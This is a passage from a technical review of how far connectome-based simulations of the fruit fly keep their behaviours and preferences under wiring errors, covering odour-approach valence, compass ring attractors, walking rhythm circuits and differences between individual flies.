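The fly experiments are sound evidence about fox, but it is less clear that the model predicted their results. Christie and colleagues used weights of 0.37 to 0.39 millivolts, 35 to 42 percent above the original weight and outside the range that Shiu's group had checked. When Asis repeated the simulation at those weights, at most 17 of the 307 reward neurons responded, compared with roughly 200 in Christie's simulation, and silencing fox did not reduce the number. Asis suggests that the two versions may differ in a setting the published description omits, such as the cut-off for weak connections. At the original weight and with weak connections dropped, none of the 307 neurons responded to sugar. A copy with those settings would extend its proboscis for sugar but could not learn from it as a reward.

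The approach has also worked outside feeding. Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, ran a similar simulation on a male fly's nerve cord and predicted that a group of eight neurons would influence the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape. Activating the eight neurons optogenetically in living flies made the giant fibre easier to excite, which confirmed the influence.

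### Strong stimuli and shared responses

Nearly all of these successes involve coarse responses to strong stimuli. In the screen, a bright light activated a whole cell type, and the team recorded whether the rostrum moved within five seconds. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and recommend using it only to predict broad differences, such as whether more bitterness reduces feeding.

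Silencing a single neuron in the model reduced MN9's activity most when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other pathways compensated for the silenced neuron. A copy tested only with concentrated sugar could therefore seem to tolerate errors that would stop it responding to a trace of sugar.

The model has no hunger or thirst either. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) reported that hunger amplifies the sugar signal at particular neurons early in the pathway. A living fly is more interested in sugar when it is hungry, but the model responds to a given stimulus the same way every time. It therefore reproduces the fly's response in one state but not how that response changes with need, which is a large part of the disposition.

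The wiring came from one female, and the experiments used other flies. A prediction could be confirmed only if it concerned behaviour that flies share, such as extending the proboscis for sugar but not for bitter tastes. If the mapped female had an unusual liking for some taste, none of the 164 comparisons would have shown whether the model preserved it.

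## Approach and avoidance in a damaged fly simulation

Walking to the source of a smell is closer to wanting something than extending the proboscis, which is a reflex, because the animal has to keep correcting its course until it arrives. Minnick and colleagues damaged their simulated fly in several ways and counted how often it still reached an odour. This experiment comes closer than any other to measuring how much error a preference tolerates, but it compares damaged and undamaged simulations of one wiring map, BANC, rather than a simulation and the living fly the map was made from.

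### How a smell gets its value

A fly's olfactory receptor neurons send signals to the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. Projection neurons carry the signals on to the mushroom body, where each odour activates a small share of the about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. The pattern of active Kenyon cells identifies the odour. The Kenyon cells converge on only 34 output neurons per side, most of which respond to any smell.

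The output neurons influence whether the fly approaches or retreats. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) put about 20 flies at a time in a dark, round arena. They lit two of its four quarters with red light, which activated chosen output neurons optogenetically. Some types of neuron drew flies into the lit quarters and others drove them out, even with no odour present. Every type that repelled flies released glutamate, and every type that attracted them released GABA or acetylcholine.

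Learning changes the balance between the two groups. Punishment and reward activate different dopamine neurons, which release dopamine in different compartments of the mushroom body. Dopamine that arrives while a Kenyon cell is firing weakens that cell's synapses onto the output neurons in the same compartment. An odour paired with punishment therefore activates the approach neurons less strongly.

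Minnick's group turned this balance into a number. Of the 104 output neurons in BANC, they counted 75 as driving approach and 25 as driving avoidance, according to transmitter, and left four out. Every 50 milliseconds the simulation calculates the valence

$$v = \frac{A - R}{37.35}$$

where $A$ is the number of spikes from approach neurons and $R$ the number from avoidance neurons. The result can't go beyond 1.5 in either direction. In the undamaged fly, approach neurons fire about 103 spikes per step and avoidance neurons about 50, which gives a valence of 1.41.

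Of the two fixed rules that join the network to the body, the input rule sets the firing of the olfactory receptor neurons at around 120 spikes per second, higher on the side where the odour is stronger. The output rule sets the size of each leg's steps from its motor neurons, then adjusts one side to steer. If the valence is positive, the rule shortens the steps on the side with more odour, which turns the fly towards the source. If it is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns away. The multiplier for the shortened side is

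$$m = 1 - 0.8\,|e|\,|v|$$

with a minimum of 0.3. Here $e$ measures the difference in odour between left and right, and a difference of 0.4 percent is enough to bring it almost to its maximum of 1. At that point any valence above about 0.9 gives the same sharpest possible turn. The undamaged fly's 1.41 is well past this.

### What abolishes approach

In the nine-arena test, many of the 32 odour sources were behind walls. Twenty simulated flies ran each arena with the measured wiring, with the rewired control, and with the measured wiring minus its Kenyon cells and output neurons.

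| Network | Valence | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 1.41 | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired | 0.11 | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 0 | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | – | 2.20 (7%) |

The damaged flies had higher median speeds than the undamaged fly, so impaired movement does not explain their loss of approach. The rewired fly had not come to dislike the odour either. Its output neurons fired only 7.5 spikes per step, compared with 154 in the undamaged fly, but most of those spikes still came from approach neurons.

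To test whether valence was what the damaged flies lacked, the researchers set it by hand in a smaller arena with three sources behind a wall. A fly without its mushroom body reached none of them, but with its valence fixed at either 1.44 or 0.7, it reached all three in every run. An undamaged fly with its valence fixed at 0 walked normally but reached none of the sources.

The flies were also responding to the odour, not just repeating a successful path. When the team replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a start rotated by 30 degrees and ignored the network's output, the fly reached 2 percent of the sources. A fly that could still smell reached 94 percent from the same rotated start. By the standard used earlier for an animal without beliefs, this is a disposition aimed at an outcome, because the fly's movements change when the position of the source changes. However, the hand-written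 rule supplies part of that disposition.

### Random and targeted losses

The closest thing to a tolerance curve comes from tests in the three-source arena, where the team removed neurons from the simulated flies. The team never removed the neurons that connect the network to the body, such as the receptor neurons, the output neurons of the mushroom body and the leg motor neurons. When the team removed neurons at random, each of the 20 flies lost a different set.

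| Neurons removed | Average sources reached, of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 5% at random | 2.53 |
| 10% at random | 2.20 |
| 20% at random | 2.50 |
| 30% at random | 1.30 |
| 50% at random | 0.30 |
| The 1% with the most synapses | 0 |

Removing up to a fifth of the neurons at random reduces performance fairly little, while removing half eliminates nearly all of it. The exact tolerance depends on the standard. If a copy must reach at least 2.5 sources on average, copies missing 20 percent of their neurons pass but those missing 10 percent fail. The tolerance is therefore only 5 percent if copies must also pass at every smaller loss. The dip at 10 percent may well be due to chance, since each average comes from about 20 runs.

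In a separate test, the team removed 4,608 neurons at random, as many as in the mushroom-body lesion and about 2.7 percent of the network. Seventeen flies reached all three sources and three reached none. The average of 2.55 sources again obscures this split, because it could be mistaken for a mild impairment in every fly. A single copy with this much damage would have about a 15 percent chance of complete failure, although that estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 flies.

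Removing the 1 percent of neurons with the most synapses was worse than removing half at random, but this result is weak evidence about preferences. The firing of the leg motor neurons fell from about 154 spikes per second to 6, and in 11 of the 20 runs the simulation broke down as the body fell. These flies had lost the ability to walk, and might have approached the odour if their legs had worked. The same doubt applies to heavy random removal, because leg motor activity fell steeply there too. Minnick and colleagues accept that this test can't separate navigation from walking. Reporting the valence of each damaged network would have helped, since a network can keep a strong positive valence even when the fly's legs don't move.

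The location of a loss matters more than its size. Removing the 4,608 cells of the mushroom body abolished approach in all 20 flies but barely affected the leg motor neurons. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model of the male fly's nervous system. Removing about 74,000 neurons at random always pushed the motor neurons' response to sensory input outside the permitted error, but a computer search found about 157,600 neurons that could be removed without exceeding it. Only 93 cells remained besides the protected sensory and motor neurons. The permitted error was generous, and the result applies to a simplified network, not a living brain.

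In living flies, a very small loss can reverse a preference. Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*, blocked three types of glutamate-releasing output neuron, a handful of cells in all. Untrained flies normally avoided the odours in the experiment, but with those cells blocked they approached one of the odours at the two lower concentrations tested, though not at the highest. Blocking only one of the three types weakened the avoidance without reversing it. A copy that lost these few cells would have a negligible overall error rate but might approach a smell that the original avoided.

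### A large change that arrivals do not show

Minnick's group also let the simulated fly learn by allowing 8,377 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons to weaken. All of these connections were in compartments that receive dopamine during punishment. While an imposed punishment signal was on, each connection weakened in proportion to a learning rate, the recent firing of its Kenyon cell and the firing of its output neuron. The group trained each fly in six episodes of six seconds, presenting the odour and the punishment signal together, and then tested it.

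| Learning rate | Valence after training | Flies reaching the odour, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 0.00003 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.33 | 0 |

At the highest rate shown, the approach neurons' output fell from 103 to 37 spikes per step, below that of the avoidance neurons, which stayed at about 50. Every fly reached the source before training, but afterwards the typical fly never came within 19 millimetres of it.

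In the second row, which matters most for copying, the valence had fallen by more than two-thirds, yet every fly still arrived. An experimenter who counted only arrivals would conclude that the training had no effect. At a valence of 0.44, the steering rule still shortens the steps on the odour side to about 65 percent of their normal size, which is enough to bring the fly to the source, though less directly. Fewer flies arrived only when the valence came close to zero. In a variant of the experiment that left it at 0.03, the flies walked past the odour, and 2 of 20 happened to reach it.

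A copying error that weakened the valence by the same amount would be just as hard to detect. The copy would pass a test with only one odour to choose. But it might fail where the original succeeded if the odour competed with something else the fly wanted, or if a mild punishment pushed the remaining valence below zero. These tests, or reading the output neurons directly, would detect the error earlier than counting arrivals does.

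### Learning from punishment alone

To check whether the trained fly's avoidance was the learned response to a harmful smell that it appeared to be, the team repeated the training with the punishment signal on and the odour absent. An animal that learns by association should still like the odour afterwards, since it never experienced the two together. But the simulated fly lost its liking almost as completely as before. Its valence fell to −0.29, and none of the 20 flies reached the source.

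The explanation is that too many Kenyon cells fired. An odour activates 5 to 10 percent of them in a living fly, but it activated 68 percent in the simulation, and about 67 percent kept firing without any odour once activity had started. The punishment signal therefore weakened much the same synapses whether or not the fly was smelling anything. Different odours were also hard to tell apart, because the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells for one odour overlapped by 90 percent with those for another.

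Most of this excess activity came from one class of cell in the antennal lobe. In BANC, the software predicts that 105 local neurons there release acetylcholine, and these neurons form an excitatory loop with the projection neurons. In living flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, which the map leaves out. The simulation treats every chemical synapse of these cells as excitatory at full strength, and the loop sustains itself.

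The researchers then reduced the output of these 105 cells to 0.15 of its original strength, and this change alone made learning associative. They chose 0.15 because it was the largest value they tested that brought Kenyon cell activity close to the range measured in flies and kept the codes for two odours reasonably distinct.

| Network and training | Valence after training | Flies reaching the odour, of 20 |
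|---|---|---|
| As mapped, odour with punishment | −0.33 | 0 |
| As mapped, punishment alone | −0.29 | 0 |
| Scaled, odour with punishment | −0.53 | 0 |
| Scaled, punishment alone | 1.38 | 20 |

Before training, all the flies reached the odour with either network, so behaviour did not distinguish the two. Their valences were also nearly equal, partly because the team gave the scaled network its own divisor. The error in the antennal lobe left the existing preference intact but disrupted how preferences are revised. A test of the copy's current preferences would therefore miss the fault, and after one bad experience the copy might turn against unrelated smells.

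Tests outside the body show how far such a change would spread to other odours. After training on one odour, the scaled network also responded less to others, and the drop was larger for odours that shared more receptor channels with the trained one. Living flies generalise in a similar way. In the network as mapped, the response to a second odour fell as much as the response to the trained one, regardless of how many channels they shared.

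### The cell with the wrong sign

APL, the inhibitory neuron that has the wrong sign in BANC, is a large cell on each side of the brain that keeps the Kenyon cells' activity sparse. In the simulation, the two APL cells instead excite the Kenyon cells through 22,926 synapses. When Minnick and colleagues corrected both signs, the share of active Kenyon cells fell only from 68 to 42 percent, still far above the range in living flies. Correcting every other sign that biologists have verified made no further difference. Scaling the antennal-lobe cells brought the share down to about 6 percent, even with APL's sign still wrong.

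So the sign error was real and fairly large, but repairing it would not have been enough. APL does matter for learning in the living animal. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that silencing APL in fly larvae impaired their ability to associate an odour with fructose, but did not change their existing preferences for either. Silencing one cell type in a real nervous system therefore produced the same split between having a preference and revising it.

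The antennal-lobe fault also occurs outside BANC and in another group's software. Asis, using the FlyWire map of another female fly, found that the sets of projection neurons responding to different odours overlapped by 96 percent. Reversing the sign of 44 local neurons separated the odours but left only 0.7 percent of Kenyon cells active, so Asis multiplied the strength of their inputs by eight. After these repairs, training with punishment cut the approach neurons' response to the punished odour from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while responses to other odours changed little.

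Asis also tested whether the simulated fly could reverse what it had learned more than once. One version of the learning rule could only weaken synapses, while the other also strengthened them when dopamine arrived before the odour. After the first round of punishment, flies with either rule slowed from 2.14 millimetres per second to about 0.2. Flies whose synapses could also strengthen recovered almost fully and learned again in all four cycles of training and reversal. Flies whose synapses could only weaken recovered less than half their speed once, and then stayed slow. The two versions had the same wiring and initial preference and responded alike to the first punishment, so the difference appeared only when the test tried to undo the learning.

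An analyst might easily have kept or left out connections of fewer than five synapses in the map, but the choice affected how memories interacted. With those connections left out, learning about a second odour weakened the memory of the first 2.3 times as much as an equal period without training. With them kept, it weakened the memory only 0.67 times as much. Each version was run only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

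### One number and a hand-written rule

Minnick's interface is untrained, but it contains the instruction to turn towards or away from an odour. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole loop to see how much of the navigation came from that instruction. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources, compared with 30.25 for the original, and missed the level of agreement Muñoz Arias had set in advance. As in the original, a fly with a rewired network reached far fewer sources, 6.2 in the rebuilt version. With the odour rule switched off, the fly with the measured wiring reached 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk, although its network still produced the full valence.

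Muñoz Arias then fixed the valence at 1 in every network. The network with the measured wiring reached 23.5 sources, the one with shuffled wiring 22.9 and the one without a mushroom body 24.8. The connectome therefore contributed only one number to finding the odour, the preference itself. Because every arrival depends on the same positive valence, reaching 30 sources is not 30 separate pieces of evidence that the preference survived.

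The comparison with shuffled wiring also gave a different result in a second animal. In the male fly's map, the shuffled network kept a valence of 1.27 and reached 23.6 sources, compared with 19.7 for the real network. Muñoz Arias divided each network's valence by its own resting balance, so a shuffled network can keep a value near 1. Minnick's group used the same divisor for the real and shuffled networks. The gap between real and shuffled wiring therefore depends partly on how the modeller scales the readout.

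The choice of output neurons matters as much. Minnick and colleagues first measured valence as the total activity of all 104, without separating approach neurons from avoidance neurons. Training in every compartment lowered the valence from 1.44 to 0.24, but 19 of 20 flies still went to the odour. A total can't become negative, so no amount of learning could have produced avoidance. When they separated the two groups but let punishment act in every compartment, both groups weakened and the fly became indifferent. It turned away only when they used a signed balance between the groups and confined punishment to certain compartments. Both choices follow what biologists know about living flies, but the modellers had to supply them.

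The simulated preference also depends on the mushroom body in a way that a real fly's untrained preferences do not. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, a review, describes experiments in which destroying the mushroom body with chemicals abolished learned aversion to odours but left innate aversion intact. Owald and colleagues suggest that in an untrained fly the outputs for approach and avoidance cancel, so blocking all of them changes little. The simulated preference starts at 1.41 instead of near zero, partly because three-quarters of the output neurons the simulation reads count towards approach. The steering rule also omits the lateral horn, the region that probably drives innate responses to smell. The damage experiments therefore measured the tolerance of an attraction that the model's design helped to create.

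All of Minnick's results also come from one animal's map, which lacks about four-fifths of the Kenyon cells' output synapses. The 20 flies in each test are runs of the same network with different random input, starting conditions and, in some tests, random damage. They show how reliably this network behaves, but not whether another fly's network would keep its preferences under the same errors.

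## Functions that fail after small errors

Minnick's simulated fly still reached most odour sources with a fifth of its neurons missing. Models of a fly's compass, the circuit that tracks which way the animal is facing, can fail when every connection changes by 1 percent. Much of the difference arises because the simulated fly only needs a valence that stays clearly above zero to approach an odour, while a compass has to hold any direction in a continuous range without drifting.

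### Attractors and fine tuning

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. A memory with a few separate stable states works like a marble in an egg box, which rolls back into its hollow if nudged and stays there even if the box tilts a little. A network called a continuous attractor works like a marble in a level groove. The marble can rest anywhere along the groove, so its position can record any value in a range, but the slightest tilt sends it rolling to one end.

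The fly's compass appears to be a continuous attractor closed into a ring. Fewer than 50 cells, the EPG neurons, form a circle, and the active ones make a bump whose position follows the fly's heading. The bump persists in darkness. *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, 2017) describes using light in tethered flying flies to replace the heading the circuit represented with an artificial one, which the circuit then maintained.

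Simple arithmetic shows why a continuous memory is delicate. Suppose a network stores a number as a level of activity $x$, and at each step feeds that activity back to itself multiplied by $m$. After 40 steps the level is

$$x_{40} = m^{40}\,x_0$$

If $m$ is exactly 1, the stored number does not change. If $m$ is 0.99, only 67 percent of it remains after 40 steps, and if $m$ is 1.01, it grows to 149 percent. A memory with two states can be built from a neuron that switches fully on when its feedback is above 0.5 and off otherwise. With the same 1 percent error, the feedback is 0.99 or 1.01 when the neuron is on, so the neuron returns to exactly 1 at every step and the error never builds up. This memory would fail only if the feedback fell by half.

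*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes two neurons that receive a constant input of 1 and inhibit each other with a strength of 1. Any two activities that add up to 1 are stable, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If the inhibition is 1 percent too weak, the difference between the neurons slowly shrinks until they are equally active. If it is 1 percent too strong, the difference grows until one neuron falls silent. If the two activities represented how much an animal wanted two foods, the weaker inhibition would turn a mild preference into indifference, and the stronger inhibition would turn it into a complete preference.

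The damage takes time to build up, though. Ságodi and colleagues prove that a small change to a well-behaved continuous attractor leaves a slow groove close to the original one. Activity still returns quickly to the groove but then drifts along it, and the average error after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the fastest drift. When they randomly altered a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, the ring of states survived, but activity could rest at only 2 to 12 points on it, some of them unstable. They also trained networks to keep track of an angle. Networks with similar errors over the trained period could have very different errors later, so a short test can make a copy look more faithful than it is.

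Small networks tolerate less wiring error than large ones, at least when the errors in different connections are independent. According to Janelia, where the neuroscientist Marcella Noorman studied the problem, four neurons are enough for a ring attractor if their connections are carefully adjusted.

### Nine versions of the compass

Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, tested compass models against the kinds of error reconstruction produces. They extracted the compass circuit, a little over 400 neurons, from the hemibrain, FlyWire, BANC and the male fly's map. They also added five more versions from three of the same flies. These differed from the main versions in how weak connections were filtered, in proofreading or in the software used to detect synapses.

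Each pathway between two cell types divides its strength among neurons at different angles around the ring. The distance between two versions is the share of that strength that would have to move to turn one into the other, averaged across pathways. For example, if a pathway sends 60 percent of its strength to neurons with the same heading and 40 percent to their neighbours in one version, but 50 percent to each in the other, the distance for that pathway is 0.10.

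| What differs between the versions | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| A random 10% of connections removed | 0.032 |
| Proofreading, same fly | 0.000 (male) and 0.104 (BANC) |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| Different flies | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the synapse detector changed the measured wiring by about four-fifths of the smallest difference between two flies. On three other measures of distance, the proportion ranged from 56 to 115 percent. The result comes from one fly and one pair of detectors, and the alternative detector is old, so current detectors may differ less. Most of the comparisons between flies also include differences in imaging and software, because only the hemibrain and the male map, which are 0.117 apart, come from the same family of methods.

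### A 1 percent change in every weight

For each of the four flies, Yad and Nabila trained networks to hold a heading for 40 time steps after a brief cue. Training adjusted the inputs, the readout, and the gain of each neuron or cell type, but not the synapse counts. Of the 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing.

The researchers then took two networks of each kind per fly and scaled all their weights up or down. A 1 percent change raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees, and a 2 percent change to between 21 and 51 degrees. To hold a heading, the trained compass networks used feedback very close to the critical value of 1, with a median multiplier between 0.998 and 1.014 for each type of network. Shiu's feeding model, by contrast, kept 90 percent of its predictions when every synapse became 30 percent weaker.

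The likely cause of this sensitivity is the task combined with a training method that rewarded accuracy but not robustness. The fly's particular wiring is not the cause. In a pilot study, networks trained on thoroughly shuffled wiring also held a heading to within a few degrees, and a 1 percent change disrupted them about as badly.

Restoring the weak connections that a filter had removed from the male fly's map also disrupted its networks. The two versions of the map come from the same animal and are only 0.022 apart, less than the distance produced by deleting a tenth of the connections at random. Yet the error rose to between 13 and 74 degrees. The distance measure compares the pattern of each pathway and ignores its total strength, so it can miss changes that strongly affect a finely tuned circuit.

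In the main experiment, Yad and Nabila transplanted the trained values from one fly's network to the matching neurons in another's and tested the result without further training. All the transplants failed, with a median error for each pair of flies between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as guessing. Moving a network's values back onto its own wiring by the same procedure worked, so the matching procedure did not cause the failures. Rescaling all the weights by the best single factor lowered the median error only from 87 to 83 degrees.

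Yad and Nabila preregistered the transplant predictions and their criteria for recognising a ring attractor. The real wirings met these criteria, and the transplants met the registered definition of fragile transfer. A third prediction, that transplants would do worse between more distant wirings, failed because nearly every transplant was already close to chance. The 1 percent test and the analyses of refitting, noise and different versions of the same fly were exploratory. The researchers also registered a task in which the compass would track turns but did not run it, so the results cover only its ability to hold a heading.

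### Repairing a transplant

Modellers often carry parameters from one map to another, as Minnick's group did when it used the weight fitted to FlyWire on BANC. A laboratory might also fit a copy's missing values and later replace its wiring with a corrected map of the same brain. Yad and Nabila tested how much of the resulting damage they could repair by refitting about 30 gains, one for each cell type, and leaving everything else fixed. They used networks trained with some noise because those were more likely to keep working after the move.

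| Difference between the wirings | Median error before refitting | After refitting | Transplants below 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Refitting repaired most of the damage from filtering, but much less of the damage from a new detector or a different fly. The remaining error increased with the distance between the wirings. At similar distances, the error was similar whether the difference came from the software or the animal.

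Training with noise made the networks more robust but less precise. At the highest noise level, training randomly changed the overall strength of the weights by about 3 percent and the strength of individual synapses by about 10 percent, removed 5 percent of synapses, and disturbed the neurons' activity.

| Noise in training | Error on own wiring | Error with all weights 5% weaker |
|---|---|---|
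| None | 0.6° | 67° |
| Quarter | 7.9° | 46° |
| Half | 11.7° | 25° |
| Full | 21.4° | 22° |

At full noise, weakening the weights has little effect, but the network is off by more than 20 degrees even without weakening. Noise helped only some transplants. Between the male and the hemibrain, the median error fell from 79 degrees without noise to 53 degrees at half the full noise level, while transplants involving FlyWire or BANC stayed close to chance.

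### Why the living compass may be less fragile

The wiring of each of these flies may still be suitable for a compass, despite the transplant failures. In *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024) turned synapse counts from the hemibrain into an exact ring attractor by choosing a few scale factors, one for each kind of connection between the EPG neurons and a group of inhibitory neurons. When they varied the counts by about 90 percent, choosing new factors almost always restored the attractor. According to Yad and Nabila, a later version of the study obtained a ring attractor from each of the four flies' maps.

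Biswas and colleagues first averaged the counts across eight repeating units of the circuit, which removed irregularities that a copy of one fly would have to keep. Even so, their result shows that the compass can tolerate large wiring errors if something readjusts its gains afterwards. They suggest that a living brain may make this adjustment by monitoring how stable its own activity is, a mechanism that a simulation with fixed gains lacks.

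A modeller knows that a compass circuit should hold every direction equally well, and can readjust a copy accordingly. Preferences have no such general standard. Refitting can make a copy like sugar more or less, but only measurements of the original can show how strong that preference should be.

Real flies also don't hold a heading perfectly. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that the mismatch between the bump and the true heading grew over time. After 40 seconds, the mean squared change in this mismatch was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright visual cue. In the nine flies with enough data from periods without turning, they could not establish that darkness caused extra drift over a few seconds, so some of the error may build up while the fly turns. Flies seem to have a slowly drifting compass that they correct by sight, and a copy without working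 eyes would lose that correction.

### Three neurons that carry a rhythm

Walking depends on a different kind of attractor, a repeating cycle that activity returns to after a disturbance. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs. They gave the cells random but plausible electrical properties, then stimulated DNg100, a neuron that makes flies walk. The leg motor neurons fired rhythmically in most simulations.

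The rhythm survived when the team added random noise of up to 10 percent to the connection weights, roughly the uncertainty they estimate for synapse counts. This was a gentler test than changing every weight in the same direction, because the noise was independent for each connection. It also never added connections or reversed signs. A cycle also doesn't have to hold a particular value, so it can run slightly faster or slower and still drive the legs.

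The team searched for the source of the rhythm by silencing interneurons one at a time and restoring any whose loss stopped it. In 62 percent of 1,024 runs, the search ended with the same three interneurons. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2. E2 excites I1, which inhibits both E1 and E2. As their activity falls, I1 loses its excitation and falls silent too, and the cycle starts again.

*ApproxBrain* re-examined this reduced circuit of 148 neurons (the three interneurons, the stimulated cell and 144 motor neurons). The study ran each variant 32 times with different random cell properties and measured how far its rhythm score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell below the full network's.

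| Neurons kept | Average loss | Worst loss | Trials that kept the rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 148 | 0.017 | 0.332 | 32 of 32 |
| The 148 without any one of the three interneurons | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0 of 32 |
| The 148 plus a fourth interneuron | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 32 of 32 |

The simulation can therefore lose 4,456 neurons and keep its rhythm, but losing any one of the three as well stops it. Replacing any of the three with its counterpart from the other side of the body also stopped the rhythm, so a modeller who chose the right cell type but the wrong side would lose the function.

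The average loss was only 0.017, but in one trial it was about twenty times as large. Even the perfect record over 32 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. The fourth interneuron, an inhibitory cell, greatly reduced the worst loss, but an analyst looking only for the smallest circuit that passes would leave it out.

The inhibitory neuron I1 is essential to the rhythm in the reduced circuit but not in the full one. When Pugliese and colleagues silenced I1 in the full circuit of 4,604 neurons, other inhibitory neurons compensated and the rhythm continued. Silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm in both circuits. A copy that has lost its spare neurons may therefore behave normally until one more error removes a neuron that the original could have lost without failing.

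The reduced three-neuron circuit also failed to speed up under stronger stimulation, which a test of rhythm doesn't measure. In the full simulation, stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the rhythm faster, and in the team's experiments, stronger light on the same neurons made headless flies walk faster. A copy built from the reduced circuit could still step, but would not speed up in response to a stronger command.

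These results come from a simulation, and *ApproxBrain* notes that its test is partly circular, because Pugliese's group used the same simulation to find the three neurons. The circuit in living flies may be different. A second team, led by Salil Bidaye, traced the wiring from neurons known to control walking and found a circuit of five neurons, only one of which is among Pugliese's three (The Transmitter, *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, 2026). Neither team knows exactly why the circuits differ, although both point to their different methods.

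### The location of an error and the task

How much error a circuit tolerates depends on where the error falls and what the circuit computes. In the male fly's whole nervous system, the *ApproxBrain* search found 62,844 neurons whose removal lowered a score for the motor response by 0.007. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.727 on average.

Errors in connections can have equally uneven effects. Yad and Nabila describe earlier work in which moving 10 percent of the compass's connections raised its error from about 2 degrees to 13. All of those connections were between pairs of neurons linked in only one direction. Moving twice as many connections between neurons linked in both directions did no harm. The one-way changes mattered because they altered the strength of whole pathways.

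Which neurons matter also depends on the task. *ApproxBrain* repeated its search of the walking simulation, requiring only that enough motor neurons oscillate individually, not that they reach an average rhythm score. The two searches kept 4 and 10 interneurons respectively, with only 3 in common. Neither set is necessarily the smallest possible, but a copy trimmed to preserve one function could easily lose the other.

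*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in the fly larva, the overall size of the brain's response depends on how many partners each neuron has and how strong its connections are, while the exact wiring determines where each input goes. A copy that preserved the number of partners and the connection strengths but connected some neurons to the wrong partners could therefore have a normal overall response while sending a signal to the wrong place. Preferences depend mostly on where the signal goes, because the same smell can drive either approach or avoidance.

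### Whether values are finely balanced

Preferences may behave more like separate states, since Minnick's simulated flies still reached the odour after training had removed most of their valence. If a value consists mainly of which outcomes an animal seeks and avoids, many errors will leave it unchanged.

The way a fly stores what it has learned also offers some protection. A learned aversion to an odour is stored in weakened synapses, which keep their strength without ongoing activity. If a copy makes one of these synapses 1 percent too strong, the error stays at 1 percent instead of compounding at every step, as it does in the compass. A small error can still reverse the fly's choice when approach and avoidance are nearly equal, as Owald and colleagues suggest they are in an untrained fly.

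Motivational states may, like the compass, be sensitive to small errors. Ságodi and colleagues cite studies that found line attractors, continuous attractors shaped like a line, in the mouse brain. These appear to encode states such as aggression and changes in a female's readiness to mate. A copy's anger might fade sooner than the original's if its feedback were slightly too weak, or persist or grow if the feedback were too strong. One of the studies found that the attractor depended on neuropeptides, which a wiring map does not record.

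When an animal values two things almost equally, a small copying error can easily change which one it chooses, though the original's choice would probably vary from day to day too. An error is more serious if it shifts the choice in the same direction every time. A fly can correct its compass by looking at a landmark, but no external cue shows it how much weight to give food against danger. Experience could correct some errors, for instance if a copy that undervalued sugar learned from eating it, but only if the copy's learning still worked.

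Yad and Nabila recommend checking any trained model by changing all its weights by 1 percent and running it on a second reconstruction, preferably of the same animal. Researchers could apply the same checks to a simulated fly's preference for one odour over another. If a 1 percent change in the weights shifted the preference by about 1 percent, and the shift stayed that size throughout a long trial, the preference would not be finely tuned the way the compass is. If the shift kept growing, or the preference reversed, even a very accurate wiring map might not preserve it.

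## Individual character and the average fly

A copy has typical fidelity if it behaves as members of its species generally do, and individual fidelity if it behaves like the particular animal it was copied from. Shiu's model shows a good deal of typical fidelity in feeding, but the tests used flies other than the original, so they could not measure individual fidelity.

Typical fidelity is enough for someone studying how feeding works. Preserving a person's values requires individual fidelity, because people differ in what they value. Suppose a laboratory copies a vegetarian and fills in what the scan missed with averages from a population that mostly eats meat. The copy might talk, reason and enjoy company much as the original did but order steak, which would not seem odd to a stranger.

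### How much wiring differs between flies

In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared three hemispheres, two from the FlyWire brain and one from the hemibrain, which covers most of one side of another fly's brain. They matched the cells by type and treated all the synapses from one type to another as a single connection. They found 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections in FlyWire as well. The two sides of the FlyWire brain shared only slightly more, about 60 percent, although they belonged to the same animal and had the same genes.

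Most of the connections that don't recur are weak. A connection of one synapse in the hemibrain has a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16 percent chance of appearing in both. Connections of more than ten synapses appear in the other two hemispheres over 90 percent of the time. They make up only 16 percent of connections but contain about 79 percent of the synapses. Schlegel and colleagues also give a rule that allows for differences in the maps' completeness. A connection is similarly reliable if it supplies at least 0.9 percent of the receiving type's input.

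Even when a connection recurs, its strength can be quite different. The table shows this for connections with 30 synapses in the first hemisphere.
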